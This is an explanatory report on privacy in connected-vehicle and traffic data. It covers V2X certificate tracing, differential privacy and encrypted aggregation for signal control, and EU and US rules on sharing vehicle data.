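To compare these methods, researchers need to measure how uncertain the listener is. One measure that ETSI describes is entropy:

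S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the listener assigns to car i. If eight cars are equally likely, S is 3, the maximum for eight cars. If the listener instead assigns 93% to one car and 1% to each of the other seven, S is only 0.56, equivalent to about one and a half equally likely cars. Counting the cars nearby can therefore greatly exaggerate how well a driver is hidden.

ETSI's report, Europe's main standards study, describes how to evaluate the different rules but leaves the evaluation for a later edition, so it does not yet identify which rule gives the best balance. The evidence favours keeping cars visible to their neighbours, avoiding silent periods, and putting more effort into removing exact vehicle sizes and fixed Wi-Fi identifiers.

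### Tracing a certificate after a crash

After most collisions, investigators don't need to trace a certificate because the vehicles are still at the scene. They can match a saved broadcast to one of the vehicles by time and position, then confirm the match if the car's radio still has the certificate used to sign it. This reveals nothing about anyone else. Tracing is most useful after a hit-and-run, when a roadside unit or another car may have saved the only evidence of who was there.

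The US design makes this technically possible. The pseudonym authority and the registration authority both store a fingerprint of the request that led to each certificate. The pseudonym authority could look up the fingerprint for the certificate in the broadcast, and the registration authority could then use it to find the enrolled device. The enrolment certificate contains no name either, so investigators would also need a record of which car the device was installed in.

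Brecht and colleagues give only two reasons for identifying a device: to revoke it, or to check whether several suspicious messages came from it. The registration authority does not tell the misbehaviour authority which device it has blocked. Finding a driver who fled would be a new use of the system, and the paper does not say who could approve it.

Other designs plan for tracing more openly. *SECMACE* (Khodaei, Jin and Papadimitratos, 2017) includes a "Resolution Authority" that can start the process of finding the vehicle behind a pseudonym. ETSI objects to a scheme in which cars swap certificates, partly because police might no longer be able to trace the cars. Eckhoff and Sommer quote an American technical standard that mentions "supporting law enforcement access under appropriate circumstances", but none of these sources defines the appropriate circumstances.

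Designers could leave out tracing. Khodaei and colleagues mention a fully anonymous scheme in which nobody can remove a hacked radio from the network remotely, and the car's owner has to help. This gives drivers the best protection from the authorities, but the radio could keep sending false messages until someone found the car. Eckhoff and Sommer conclude that a system with accountability cannot make abuse by the authorities technically impossible, so laws and policies have to prevent it.

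Authorities that can trace one certificate can easily go on to trace a person's past trips. Once the registration authority has identified a device, it can look up the fingerprints of that device's other requests, and the pseudonym authority can turn these into a list of certificates. If a road authority has saved broadcasts from its junctions, investigators could then reconstruct trips from long before the crash. The one-way seeds stop the public from calculating old linkage values, but they do not prevent this reconstruction, because the linkage authorities keep the original seeds.

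Investigators could also start from a place instead of a crash, and ask for the owner of every certificate that a receiver picked up near a protest. The computers at the two authorities would be unable to distinguish this from a hundred hit-and-run requests.

A court is the best body to approve tracing, because it is independent of the police and the organisations that run the system. An order should name one certificate and a short period around the crash, and the authorities should reveal only which device used that certificate. They should also publish how many certificates they trace each year. Deleting the fingerprints after a few months would make older broadcasts much harder to trace, provided the linkage authorities also deleted their old seeds. Some late investigations would fail, but police usually know about a hit-and-run within hours and could ask for the relevant record to be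 kept.

Even strict control of these records would not prevent all tracing. *V-TRACE* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) presents software that follows a misbehaving vehicle through certificate changes by recognising patterns in its messages. The software worked in simulation and needs no change to existing V2X standards. It could help stop an attacker quickly, but someone could use similar software to follow an ordinary driver without help from the credential authorities. The law therefore also has to limit who may store the broadcasts and for how long.

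## Managing traffic without collecting individual trips

A road authority that never receives records of individual trips cannot leak them, sell them or give them to the police. The table lists six ways to limit what the authority receives or keeps, and it can combine them.

| Method | What the road authority receives | Whom drivers must trust | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on board: the car sends only a result, such as its delay at a junction | Separate results | Whoever writes the car's software | Results that someone can link into a trip |
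| Short retention: the authority deletes data soon after using it | Full traces, for a while | The authority | Anything copied before deletion |
| Totals: a company counts its cars on each stretch of road | Counts and averages | The company, which still has the trips | Very small counts; regular routes |
| Noisy totals: someone adds random errors to the counts | Approximate counts and averages | Whoever adds the noise | A limited amount about each car, which grows with every release |
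| Encrypted summation: cars combine their data without revealing it to each other | One total | At least one other participant not to collude | Whatever the total itself reveals |
| Federated learning: companies train a shared model on their own computers | A model, or changes to one | The companies, and whoever combines the changes | Details of trips that affected the model |

### Processing on board and early deletion

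A car can calculate its delay at a junction and report that it waited 22 seconds, northbound, between 8:00 and 8:15. The report doesn't show where the car came from or where it went next. But a car that passes 20 junctions sends 20 reports, and if they all arrive from one network address, the recipient can reconstruct the trip. The car should therefore send each report separately, after a random interval. Reporting a 15-minute period instead of an exact time gives only modest protection, because if 6% of cars send reports, a road with 400 cars an hour has about six reporting cars in each period.

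Data that is several hours old is good enough for a fixed signal plan, but not for a signal that adapts in real time. *Privacy-Preserving Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in a Connected Vehicle Environment* (Tan and Yang, 2023) describes an adaptive signal that uses only four pieces of data from each car: which stream of traffic it is in, whether it is queuing, how far it is from the stop line, and when it would have arrived there without a queue. The design still protects this data, because someone who broke into the systems at several junctions could follow a car from one to the next, especially while few cars are connected.

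Early deletion is simpler, but the authority first receives the full trace. If it keeps traces for five minutes, a thief who copies the database once gets five minutes of traffic instead of perhaps a year. Deletion does not stop a hacker who stays in the system for a month from collecting traces as they arrive, or an employee from watching a car live. Drivers also cannot check that the authority has deleted everything, including backups. A deletion rule is still worth having because it barely affects traffic control. The authority can calculate the totals it needs for next month's signal plan before it deletes the traces.

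### Totals for each stretch of road

A car maker that already has its customers' trips can add them up and send the road authority only the totals. This hides individual trips from the authority, though not from the car maker. It also fails on very quiet roads. If only one resident of a dead-end street has a connected car, a count of one at 2 a.m. shows when that person came home.

*Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, 2017) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct whole trips from counts of how many people were in each area at each moment. The method assumes that people mostly stay still at night and keep moving in roughly the same direction by day. On that basis, it matches the positions in one set of counts to those in the next, then joins each day's path to the most similar path from the following day. The attack needs no prior knowledge of anyone, and it reportedly recovered 73% to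 91% of people's positions.

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack and tested it on public data in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*. Even their improved version recovered at most 54% of positions for a few dozen people in Beijing and 32% for 197 taxis in Porto. They divided Porto into either nine or 49 squares, so some of the correct positions in Porto may have been lucky guesses. They concluded that the original figures depended on unusually suitable data. The attack also requires every count to cover the same people. Counts of moving cars don't meet that condition, because cars drop out when they park, so the danger is probably smaller for road counts than for phone data.

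It is much easier to find out whether totals include a particular person. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) introduced an attack that does this for location data, but the attacker needed real movement records from many other people. Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, removed that requirement by generating artificial records from the published totals. They tested whether someone who knew a person's movements could tell if totals for 1,000 people included that person. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.99.

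Learning that someone is in a company's data could hurt them if the company drives patients to a clinic, but rarely would if their car is simply in General Motors' data. The result also shows that one person can noticeably affect totals for 1,000 people, so authorities can't assume that totals are anonymous.

Authorities often hide small counts. When Guan and colleagues replaced every count of five or less with zero, the attack did little better than guessing, but the replacement also removed 99% of the nonzero counts. A road authority would lose less data on main roads, where counts are in the hundreds.

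### Noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person's data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular car. A method M of publishing results satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must be true with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the car as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the car was in the data could become at most 62% sure.

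The Laplace mechanism achieves this by adding random noise to each result. The probability density of an error of size x is:

f(x) = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the largest total change that one car can make to the results. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b. One car changes one count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale b is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8 vehicles. But a trip that passes 20 counting points changes 20 counts, so protecting the whole trip requires a Δ of 20, which raises b to 40 and the standard deviation to about 57 vehicles.

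| What the noise protects | Standard deviation | Compared with a flow of 400 | Compared with a flow of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's effect on one count | 2.8 vehicles | 0.7% | 57% |
| A trip through 20 counts | 57 vehicles | 14% | More than 1,100% |

Signal timing on busy roads can tolerate either level of noise. Suppose two crossing roads each carry 400 vehicles an hour and share the green time in proportion to their vehicle counts. If noise adds 57 vehicles to one count, that road gains about three seconds of green in a 90-second cycle.

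On a road with five vehicles, the smaller noise makes the count unreliable and the larger makes it useless. With the larger noise, the published count would have a 44% chance of being negative. The authority could replace negative counts with zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the average published count for that road would then be about 23.

An authority can reduce the noise by counting in fewer places. If each trip passes only five counting points, the standard deviation falls from 57 vehicles to 14. Averaging over 15 weekdays also reduces the noise, from 57 vehicles to about 15, but a commuter who drives the route every day is in all 15 results. The daily privacy limits add up, which raises that commuter's ε from 0.5 to 7.5. To protect all 15 trips together at ε = 0.5, the authority would need enough noise to bring the error in the average back to 57.

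Guan and colleagues tested the same two noise levels on phone data. Their attack still scored at least 0.9 when they added enough noise to protect one visit at ε = 0.5, but it did no better than guessing when they protected a whole day of up to 20 visits at the same ε. Drivers therefore learn very little from an advertised ε = 0.5 unless the authority also explains whether it protects a single visit or a whole day.

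*Optimal Real-Time Fusion of Time-Series Data Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes combining position and speed reports from cars on the US-101 motorway and adding noise before anyone estimates traffic density.

### Why blurring each position does not hide a trip

A car can also add noise to each position before sending it. The usual standard, geo-indistinguishability, requires nearby true positions to have similar chances of producing the same reported position. This can work well for a single report, such as a request for nearby restaurants, but a moving car sends a series of reports, and each one gives information about the others.

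Yadav, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Vehicle Location Privacy with Contextually-Driven Synthetic Location Generation*, tested this with an attack called VehiTrack. They took recorded taxi trips from Rome and San Francisco, with positions about 20 seconds apart, and blurred the positions. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 300 metres in that time and has to follow the roads, so VehiTrack could rule out about 82% of the places that the blurring had left possible. A neural network trained on earlier taxi trips then refined the estimates using patterns across the whole journey.

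An attack that considered each position separately had an average error of about 0.64 km in Rome and 0.51 km in San Francisco. VehiTrack reduced the error to about 0.21 km in both cities. By itself, ruling out unreachable places cut the error to about 0.31 km in San Francisco but barely helped in Rome, where most of the improvement came from the neural network.

A single position that is off by 200 metres doesn't identify a house, but cars often report from the same place many times. If a parked car sends 100 positions, each with an independent error of about 600 metres, their average will typically be about 60 metres from the car. That is roughly as close as Krumm's software came to drivers' homes using exact positions. In differential privacy, 100 reports that each limit the privacy loss to ε can together allow a loss of up to 100ε.

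Yadav and colleagues also developed a defence that chooses false positions only from places where the car could plausibly be. This raised VehiTrack's average error to between 0.31 and 0.39 km. But a position several hundred metres off can't show which junction a car is queuing at. For traffic signals, it makes more sense to calculate exact queues first and then add noise to the totals.

### Adding up encrypted data

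Someone has to calculate the exact totals before adding noise, and drivers may not trust anyone to do it. If each car adds its own noise instead, the errors accumulate. If 400 cars each add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 57, and this protects only one count. Encrypted summation avoids the problem by producing a total without revealing any car's contribution.

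Tan and Yang use additive secret sharing. Suppose a road authority needs to know how many of three cars are queuing. Cars A and C are, so their answers are 1, and car B's answer is 0. Each car splits its answer into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, using arithmetic in which the count returns to 0 after 99. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other cars.

| | Number for car A | Number for car B | Number for car C | Sum |
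|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A's answer | 37 | 25 | 39 | 101, which becomes 1 |
| Car B's answer | 64 | 11 | 25 | 100, which becomes 0 |
| Car C's answer | 50 | 90 | 61 | 201, which becomes 1 |
| What each car reports | 51 | 26 | 25 | 102, which becomes 2 |

Each car adds up the numbers in its column and reports only the total. The authority adds the three totals and learns that two cars are queuing, but not which two. Car B received the number 25 from car A, but can't tell from that number whether car A is queuing, because car A could have sent it either way.

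The exact total can still reveal one car's answer. If the owners of B and C work together and learn that the total is 2, they can subtract their own answers and find that A is queuing. Tan and Yang therefore have each car add a little noise to its report, so that no one sees the exact total. They designed the noise so that the combined amount is what the Laplace mechanism would add to a single total and doesn't grow with the number of cars.

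In this design, 50 cars at a junction must each send numbers to the 49 others, which takes 2,450 messages for every calculation. If one car loses its connection before reporting, the remaining numbers give a meaningless total and the cars have to start again. Another design, PrivacySignal, splits each car's data between two roadside units. This needs far fewer messages, but drivers have to trust that nobody controls both units.

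Homomorphic encryption also lets computers add numbers without decrypting them. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 studies that apply this or similar methods to vehicles. It recommends such methods where accuracy matters, because the results are exact. However, they require heavy computation, the encrypted data can be several times larger than the original, and sometimes a trusted organisation must distribute the keys.

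Hidden data is also harder to check. Tan and Yang assume that every car follows the rules, but a hacked car could falsely report that it is at the back of a very long queue to get a longer green light. The authority would see a suspicious total without knowing which car caused it. Cryptographic proofs could show that each hidden answer is within a permitted range, but they would require more computation.

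Encrypted summation also gives little protection if the road authority receives the same car's unencrypted safety broadcasts. Pseudonym certificates hide the car's identity, but an authority that saves the broadcasts can often reconstruct the trip. The encryption is worthwhile only if the authority deletes the broadcasts.

### Training a model without pooling trips

Some traffic software has to learn from past trips, for example to predict tomorrow's queues. In federated learning, each company keeps its trip data, trains a copy of the same model on it, and sends the resulting changes in the model to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and returns an improved model, and the process repeats.

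Road authorities and fleets can also train a model together when they have different kinds of data about the same road. An authority's detectors count every vehicle at fixed points, while a fleet has the full paths of a few vehicles. *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation* (2025) explains that fleets may be unwilling to share those paths because they can reveal where a company operates, how many vehicles it has and how it schedules them. Federated learning trains the model without sharing the paths themselves, which helps protect this business information as well as drivers' privacy.

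The changes to the model can still reveal something about the trips. Suppose one number in the model is the average delay at a junction, and a company has only one new trip through that junction. Anyone who sees the change in that number can calculate the trip's delay. Large models mix the effects of many trips, which makes this harder but not impossible. The companies can use encrypted summation so that the coordinator sees only the combined change, and add noise to limit what the finished model reveals about any one trip.

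Federated learning is more useful for forecasting traffic than for counting the cars currently waiting at a red light, which takes only a simple sum. It also suits companies that would otherwise share no data.

### Measured effects on signal control

Tan and Yang tested their signal in a simulation of one junction with about 3,000 vehicles an hour. They varied the share of vehicles sending data from 20% to 90% and repeated each test ten times. With encrypted summation alone, the controller receives exact totals and sets the same timings as it would without privacy protection, so there is no extra delay. When they added noise as well, they found only a "marginal" effect on delay.

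The controller can tolerate some noise because it estimates the arrival rate from totals across several connected cars. Suppose connected cars are 4th, 8th and 12th in a queue, and would have reached the stop line 16, 32 and 48 seconds after the light turned red. The positions add up to 24 and the times to 96, so about 24 ÷ 96 = 0.25 cars arrive each second, including cars that send no data. An error of three in the sum of positions changes this estimate by about 13%. The controller also pools data from all approaches to the junction, which further reduces the effect of noise.

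However, the privacy setting in the main tests was weak. Tan and Yang chose ε by setting a limit on the chance that someone could identify a car's direction of travel. The table shows the effect of this choice with 50 connected cars near the junction.

| Permitted chance of identifying a car's direction | ε | Standard deviation of noise in the sum of queue positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 7.8 |
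| 5%, used in the main tests | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.1 |

At ε = 3.5, someone who was 50% sure that a car was in the data could become as much as 97% sure. A queuing car also contributes to three totals each time the controller makes a decision: the number of queuing cars, their positions and their arrival times. If each total has its own ε of 3.5, the combined ε is about 10.5, which guarantees very little privacy. At ε = 0.5, the noise in the position total alone would have a standard deviation of about 23, almost as large as the sum of 24 in the example. Tan and Yang found that the signal already performed noticeably worse at the 1% setting than at 5%. Their results are good evidence that encrypted summation is compatible with signal control, but they don't show that strong differential privacy would have little effect on the signal's performance.

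In heavy traffic, all versions of the signal caused less delay than one that responds to ordinary detectors, even at a 20% penetration rate. But they caused more stops and left more cars waiting for the next green light. Tan and Yang reduced both problems with a version that compares signal timings across 400 possible values of the true traffic before choosing one. In light traffic at a 20% penetration rate, though, this version caused more delay than the detector-based signal, because the noise stays about the same size when there are fewer cars and so has a larger effect.

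Fixed signal plans allow stricter privacy because they use data from a longer period and so cover more cars. With ten times as many cars in the data, the same noise is ten times smaller relative to the totals. In *Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces*, Wang and colleagues simulated a main road with three junctions in Hangzhou, China. Two companies each had 20% of the vehicles and could give the city data on when and where their cars joined queues. Before sharing the data, each company calculated summary statistics, added noise with an ε below 1, and generated artificial data points from the result.

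More accurate data gave the city better signal timings, but only if the companies agreed to provide it. The city did best by asking for moderately accurate data that both companies were willing to share.

This is a plausible warning to cities that set strict data standards, but it depends on how much the companies value privacy. The researchers chose that value themselves and used the same one for both companies. They also report scores that combine benefits to traffic with harm to privacy, so the study doesn't show how many seconds of delay the noise would add. Its ε limits the privacy loss for a single trajectory, so the limit for a commuter with 15 trips in the data would be 15 times as high.

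Both studies are simulations, and neither covers a whole city, where one trip can affect dozens of totals. For now, noise is probably best suited to fixed signal plans for busy roads, where the counts are large and not needed immediately. Real-time signals could use encrypted totals, with noise added where traffic is heavy enough for the totals to stay usefully accurate.

### Separate records for crashes

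None of these methods can replace a crash record. In the collision between the robotaxi and the oncoming car, fault depended on when each vehicle crossed its stop line. A count of 400 vehicles an hour would be the same whichever of them had the green light, and a position that is wrong by 200 metres could not show whether a vehicle was at the junction.

Differential privacy is more fundamentally unsuitable because it limits how strongly a published result can indicate that any one vehicle was present. At ε = 0.5, a result can be at most 1.65 times as likely if the robotaxi was there as if it wasn't. This protects an innocent driver from suspicion, but it also prevents the result from ever being strong evidence against a guilty one. Adding less noise would make the result more useful in court, but it would weaken everyone's privacy.

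The authority should keep traffic data and crash evidence separate. Exact records can stay in encrypted storage on the vehicles, while the authority receives only totals or short-lived reports for traffic management. The two sets of data should not share a vehicle identifier, because someone with access to a crash record could use it to find the same car's other trips in the traffic data.

This separation removes one of the main arguments for keeping records of everyone's trips, which is that one of them might someday serve as evidence. The authority can keep the signal controller's log for years because it contains nothing about individual drivers. If someone claims that a badly timed signal contributed to a crash, that log and the totals for the junction should usually be enough to examine the timing.

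Hit-and-runs are the hardest case because a roadside unit that deletes its recorded broadcasts after five minutes will often have lost the evidence before anyone calls the police. The authority could keep an encrypted copy for a day or two, separate from the traffic system, and decrypt only the minutes around the crash under a court order. This would expose drivers to somewhat more risk if the key were stolen, but it would improve the chance of finding someone who fled.

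## Rules on sharing vehicle data with companies and public authorities

Road authorities can manage traffic without storing anyone's trips, but vehicle data is rarely shared unless a law, permit or contract requires it. Carmakers have little reason to share data they could sell. Some rules let drivers refuse to share data, some require companies to share it, and others forbid companies to sell it or send it abroad. A rule that helps with one aim can hinder another. For instance, a ban on selling location data may stop both an insurer and a traffic engineer from buying it.

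### Consent and purpose limitation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified. A company needs a legal basis to use such data, such as the person's consent, a contract, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the person. Under the rule of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one stated purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one.

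The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) treat most vehicle data as personal. Even data on tyre wear can count, because the vehicle identification number can link it to a person. The board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, asks companies to take special care with location, biometric data and anything that could reveal an offence, such as a car's speed at a known place.

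A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects connected cars in the same way as phones and computers. A company generally needs consent before it reads information stored in the car, unless the data is strictly necessary for an online service that the user requested, such as navigation. Retiming traffic signals isn't a service that drivers request, so a carmaker would normally need their consent to collect trajectories for that purpose.

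A company that obtained data under the ePrivacy rules must also get new consent or rely on a specific law before using it for another purpose. The GDPR often allows reuse for a compatible purpose, but the board says this option does not apply to such data. For example, the board says a company may not pass maintenance data to an insurer for driver profiles without consent. A carmaker that recorded cars' locations to help people find where they parked would likewise need new consent or a specific law to sell that data to a road authority.

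Consent can still provide enough data for fixed signal plans. If 30% of cars can send usable data and 20% of their owners agree, 6% of all cars will supply data, close to the 7% that engineers used in Pontiac. For real-time signals that need data from 25% of cars, 83% of the owners whose cars can send usable data would have to agree, which seems unlikely. Volunteers may also drive at different times or in different areas from everyone else, and the method used in Birmingham and Pontiac assumes a random sample.

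The board recommends processing data inside the car wherever possible. If an insurer needs a driving score, for example, the car can calculate it and send only the monthly result. A car could likewise report only its delay at a junction. The GDPR applies to pseudonymous data, in which a number replaces the name, but not to truly anonymous data.

The board also advises companies to collect location data only when the user starts a function that needs it, and to keep it for a limited time. These principles are sound, but they only work if companies follow them. More than three years after the board adopted the guidelines, the Volkswagen group was still storing precise location histories for hundreds of thousands of cars.

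### Owners, passengers and bystanders

Valid consent must be free, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to the European Data Protection Board, a company may not bundle it with the contract to buy or lease a car. The person who signs that contract might not be the person whose movements the car records.

If a car's owner agrees to share its location and then lends it to her brother, the data shows where he goes even though he hasn't agreed to share it. The board acknowledges that consent is hard to obtain from people who borrow or rent a car or buy one used. It suggests profiles that store each known driver's privacy settings, standard icons that show when the car is collecting location, and an easy way to delete data before a sale. These measures could work for a family that shares a car, but the icons don't give passengers a way to refuse.

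CLEPA, which represents Europe's car parts suppliers, wants regulators to accept contracts and legitimate interests as alternatives to consent, because a service provider may be able to contact only the owner. This is reasonable for a repair service that needs to read a fault code. It is much less convincing for a company that wants a location history, because someone who borrows the car has no contract with the company and may not know that it exists.

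A robotaxi can't realistically ask every pedestrian for consent before its cameras record them. Just Auto's *Connected vehicles not the same as smartphones says EU auto industry* reports carmakers' argument that they cannot identify passengers or pedestrians recorded by a car's sensors. That may be true of a manufacturer that deletes the images within seconds. But the board counts data as personal if someone other than the manufacturer could identify the person, and stored video of a face or number plate would often allow this.

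The board's guidelines leave out cameras that film public places, because national laws differ. An operator would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in driving safely. That interest would justify recording the street while the vehicle needs the images to drive, and keeping the video of a collision. Keeping months of video of people's front doors would be much harder to justify.

### Consent to a safety broadcast

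A driver who broadcasts a position by radio cannot know who receives it. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, examined this problem in its opinion *Parecer 03/2017 sobre o tratamento de dados pessoais* (2017). It agreed with the broadcast system's designers that safety broadcasts are personal data, because each one carries a certificate that belongs to one vehicle and a few points on a route can identify a person.

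The designers had suggested marking each message with the driver's preferences. The Working Party called this a good start but not a solution. Messages are broadcast one way, without any acknowledgement between sender and recipient, so the driver cannot limit the data to known organisations. Employees who drive company cars also cannot freely consent, because they depend on their employer.

The Working Party preferred an EU law that would eventually require V2X technology, as EU law already requires automatic emergency calling. Lawmakers would first have to show that the broadcasts were necessary and proportionate. Whatever the legal basis, the Working Party wanted every V2X function to be off by default and drivers to choose when, where and how often their cars transmit.

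Turning vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radios off by default would greatly reduce their safety benefit. If 80% of cars have radios and all of them are on, both cars can transmit in 64% of encounters. If half of those drivers never turn theirs on, the figure falls to 16%. *Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems and the New General Data Protection Regulation* (van Haaften and van Engers, 2018) points out that this could be a problem for automated vehicles that rely on V2V messages for safety, and suggests that a law could require the radio to be on, perhaps without an off switch.

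Letting drivers choose how often their cars transmit would do little to protect their privacy. Under the European rules that the Working Party examined, a car sends a message about every four metres, or three to four times a second at 50 km/h. In Eckhoff and Sommer's simulations, cars became hard to follow only when they transmitted far too rarely for collision warnings to work.

The Working Party also wanted to stop the first V2X services from collecting data about offences, including warnings that a car is running a red light. An ordinary broadcast of the car's position and speed can reveal the same danger without recording an offence.

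Even if drivers consent, they may be unable to use their other rights. Van Haaften and van Engers imagine four people in one car who each want to see the data about their trip. To get it, each would have to prove that they were in the car, and a careless company could reveal the trip to someone who wasn't. They expect this to be rare, because receivers are supposed to discard the messages after use. But they also cite research suggesting that someone could build a hidden network of receivers for a few cents per kilometre of road, and its owner would have no reason to discard the messages.

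Regulating the people who receive vehicles' broadcasts makes more sense than asking every driver for permission. The Working Party suggested making it a crime to use the messages for anything except road safety. A strict version of that ban would also stop road authorities from using them to time traffic signals, so a law should allow that use but require quick deletion.

The EU has not settled these questions. In a letter to the European Commission about a V2X regulation the Commission had adopted in March 2019, the board's chair, Jelinek (2019), wrote that it was still unclear which organisations were legally responsible for the data in V2X services. EU governments rejected the regulation that July, mainly because of a dispute about radio technology, and the board's 2021 guidelines left out V2X broadcasts.

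### Proposed changes to EU privacy law

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) is a proposal to change several data laws. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Commission wanted to remove pseudonymised data from the GDPR's scope, partly so that companies could train AI systems on it more easily.

Letting carmakers avoid the GDPR by replacing each name with a number would be risky, because a few location points can single out a person even in records without names. The most revealing location histories might then lose much of their protection.

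EU governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl adds that companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, although people could object. A pedestrian who doesn't know that a robotaxi filmed them is unlikely to object.

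None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate.

### A driver's right to pass data on

The EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to their data since 12 September 2025. A user is generally the person or company that owns, rents or leases the product. Users can obtain the data themselves or tell the manufacturer to send it to a company they choose, such as an independent garage.

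The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains what vehicle data companies and public authorities can ask for. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how EU law is interpreted.

| Type of data | Examples | Can the user claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Camera images and lidar points; steering angle; brake pressure | Yes |
| Pre-processed | Speed, position, acceleration, fault codes, trip summaries | Yes |
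| Inferred or derived | Detected objects, predicted movements, driving scores, analysis of crash severity | No |

An owner's right to data from a car depends on whether the manufacturer created new information in producing it. Software that combines several sensors to recognise a pedestrian creates new information, but adding a time or location to a sensor reading, or calculating an average, does not. After a crash, the owner could therefore claim the video but not the record of what the software recognised, which may be the more important evidence in a product defect case.

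Manufacturers must supply data of the same quality as they have themselves, and may not give independent garages a worse version than their own dealers get. They can ask companies that receive the data for reasonable compensation. If they provide data through a socket in the car, they can't make the user buy a special tool to read it.

Traffic engineers could benefit if large fleets used this right. A delivery company with 2,000 vans could send their trajectories to a firm that calculates delays for the city, without needing the van maker's approval. The company would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, because the data would show where its drivers went. The vans would also be a poor sample of ordinary traffic.

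Individual drivers are less likely to go to this trouble for slightly better traffic lights. The Data Act also bars them from using this right to send data to the largest online platforms, which the EU calls gatekeepers. These include Google's parent company, Alphabet, so drivers cannot use the Act to send their cars' data to Project Green Light. The restriction prevents Alphabet from gaining more power over data, but it excludes one of the few companies that already offer free signal advice to cities.

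The Act can also conflict with privacy by design. It covers data that the manufacturer has or can easily obtain, but the Commission says it excludes data that a car processes internally and deletes immediately. This exclusion protects drivers, but a manufacturer could also use it to keep useful data from competitors. The Commission therefore encourages carmakers to consider making data such as speed, location and mileage retrievable. A fair compromise would be for the car to delete the data unless the user turns on retrieval for a chosen service.

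Independent companies have long complained about such obstacles. FIA Region I's *GDPR application in the context of car connectivity* (2022), a study for European motoring clubs, found that privacy law and manufacturers' conditions together hindered new service providers. It recommended a law specific to cars that would combine local processing with more control for users. Tyre makers also want a law for the sector and consider the Commission's guidance only a first step, according to European Rubber Journal's *ETRMA welcomes EU guidance on vehicle data act* (2025). Both groups have a commercial interest in easier access to vehicle data, as carmakers do in limiting it.

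### A public authority's right to demand data

Under the Data Act, public bodies such as cities can demand data from a company only if they have an exceptional need. This rule is separate from a driver's right to share vehicle data, which does not entitle a city to take it.

In a public emergency such as a flood, a road authority could demand data showing which roads cars can still use. It can ask for personal data if anonymous data is not enough. Outside emergencies, it can demand only non-personal data, for a specific public task set out in law, and only after trying other ways to get the data, including buying it. Police cannot use these powers to investigate offences.

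Routine signal timing will rarely qualify, because a city can count cars with detectors or buy trajectory data and would struggle to show that it had no alternative. The rule protects privacy well but does little to help cities manage everyday traffic.

The Digital Omnibus would narrow these powers further. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* says authorities could get access only in public emergencies, and WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* gives floods and pandemics as the Commission's examples. Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* says the change would make such sharing a last resort. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says companies would face fewer unexpected demands. Companies could also refuse users' requests more easily if the data might expose trade secrets to organisations linked to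 countries with weak legal protection.

The digital rights network EDRi (2026) considers "public emergency" too vague and wants a tighter definition. Without one, a city might one day call severe congestion an emergency. A clear list of events and a fixed end date for each demand for data would help prevent that, while still letting a city use the data to find passable roads in a flood.

### National access points for traffic data

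EU countries must also run national access points, which are websites where people can find or download transport data. Road authorities, road operators and traffic information services have to make certain data available through them. Some access points store the data, while others only list where to get it.

Safety information must generally be free to users. It covers eight kinds of danger, including slippery roads, obstacles, unprotected accident sites and drivers going the wrong way. Other real-time data includes speeds, travel times and queue lengths, which navigation companies can use to warn drivers or suggest another route.

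This kind of sharing poses little risk to privacy. A warning of ice on a bridge does not have to identify the car that skidded there, and a travel time can combine data from many trips. But the company that produces the information may still have records of the original trips, which it must protect or delete.

The system works less well when whoever has the best data doesn't have to share it. The duty to share mainly covers road operators and companies that provide traffic information. A carmaker that offers no such service may not be covered, even if its servers receive reports that several cars have lost grip on the same bend. Extending the duty to any manufacturer whose cars already report dangers would improve safety without requiring data about individual trips.

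### City demands for trip data

American cities have often required companies to share trip data as a condition of a permit. In 2018 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation developed the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common format for sending cities data about rental scooters. Many other cities now use it, and newer versions also cover taxis and robotaxis.

Los Angeles required scooter companies to report where and when each trip began and ended, and the route taken. The data did not include the rider's name. The city wanted to know whether companies put too many scooters on the streets, blocked pavements or neglected poorer districts. It also wanted to plan cycle lanes, and did not want to rely on statistics from the companies it regulated.

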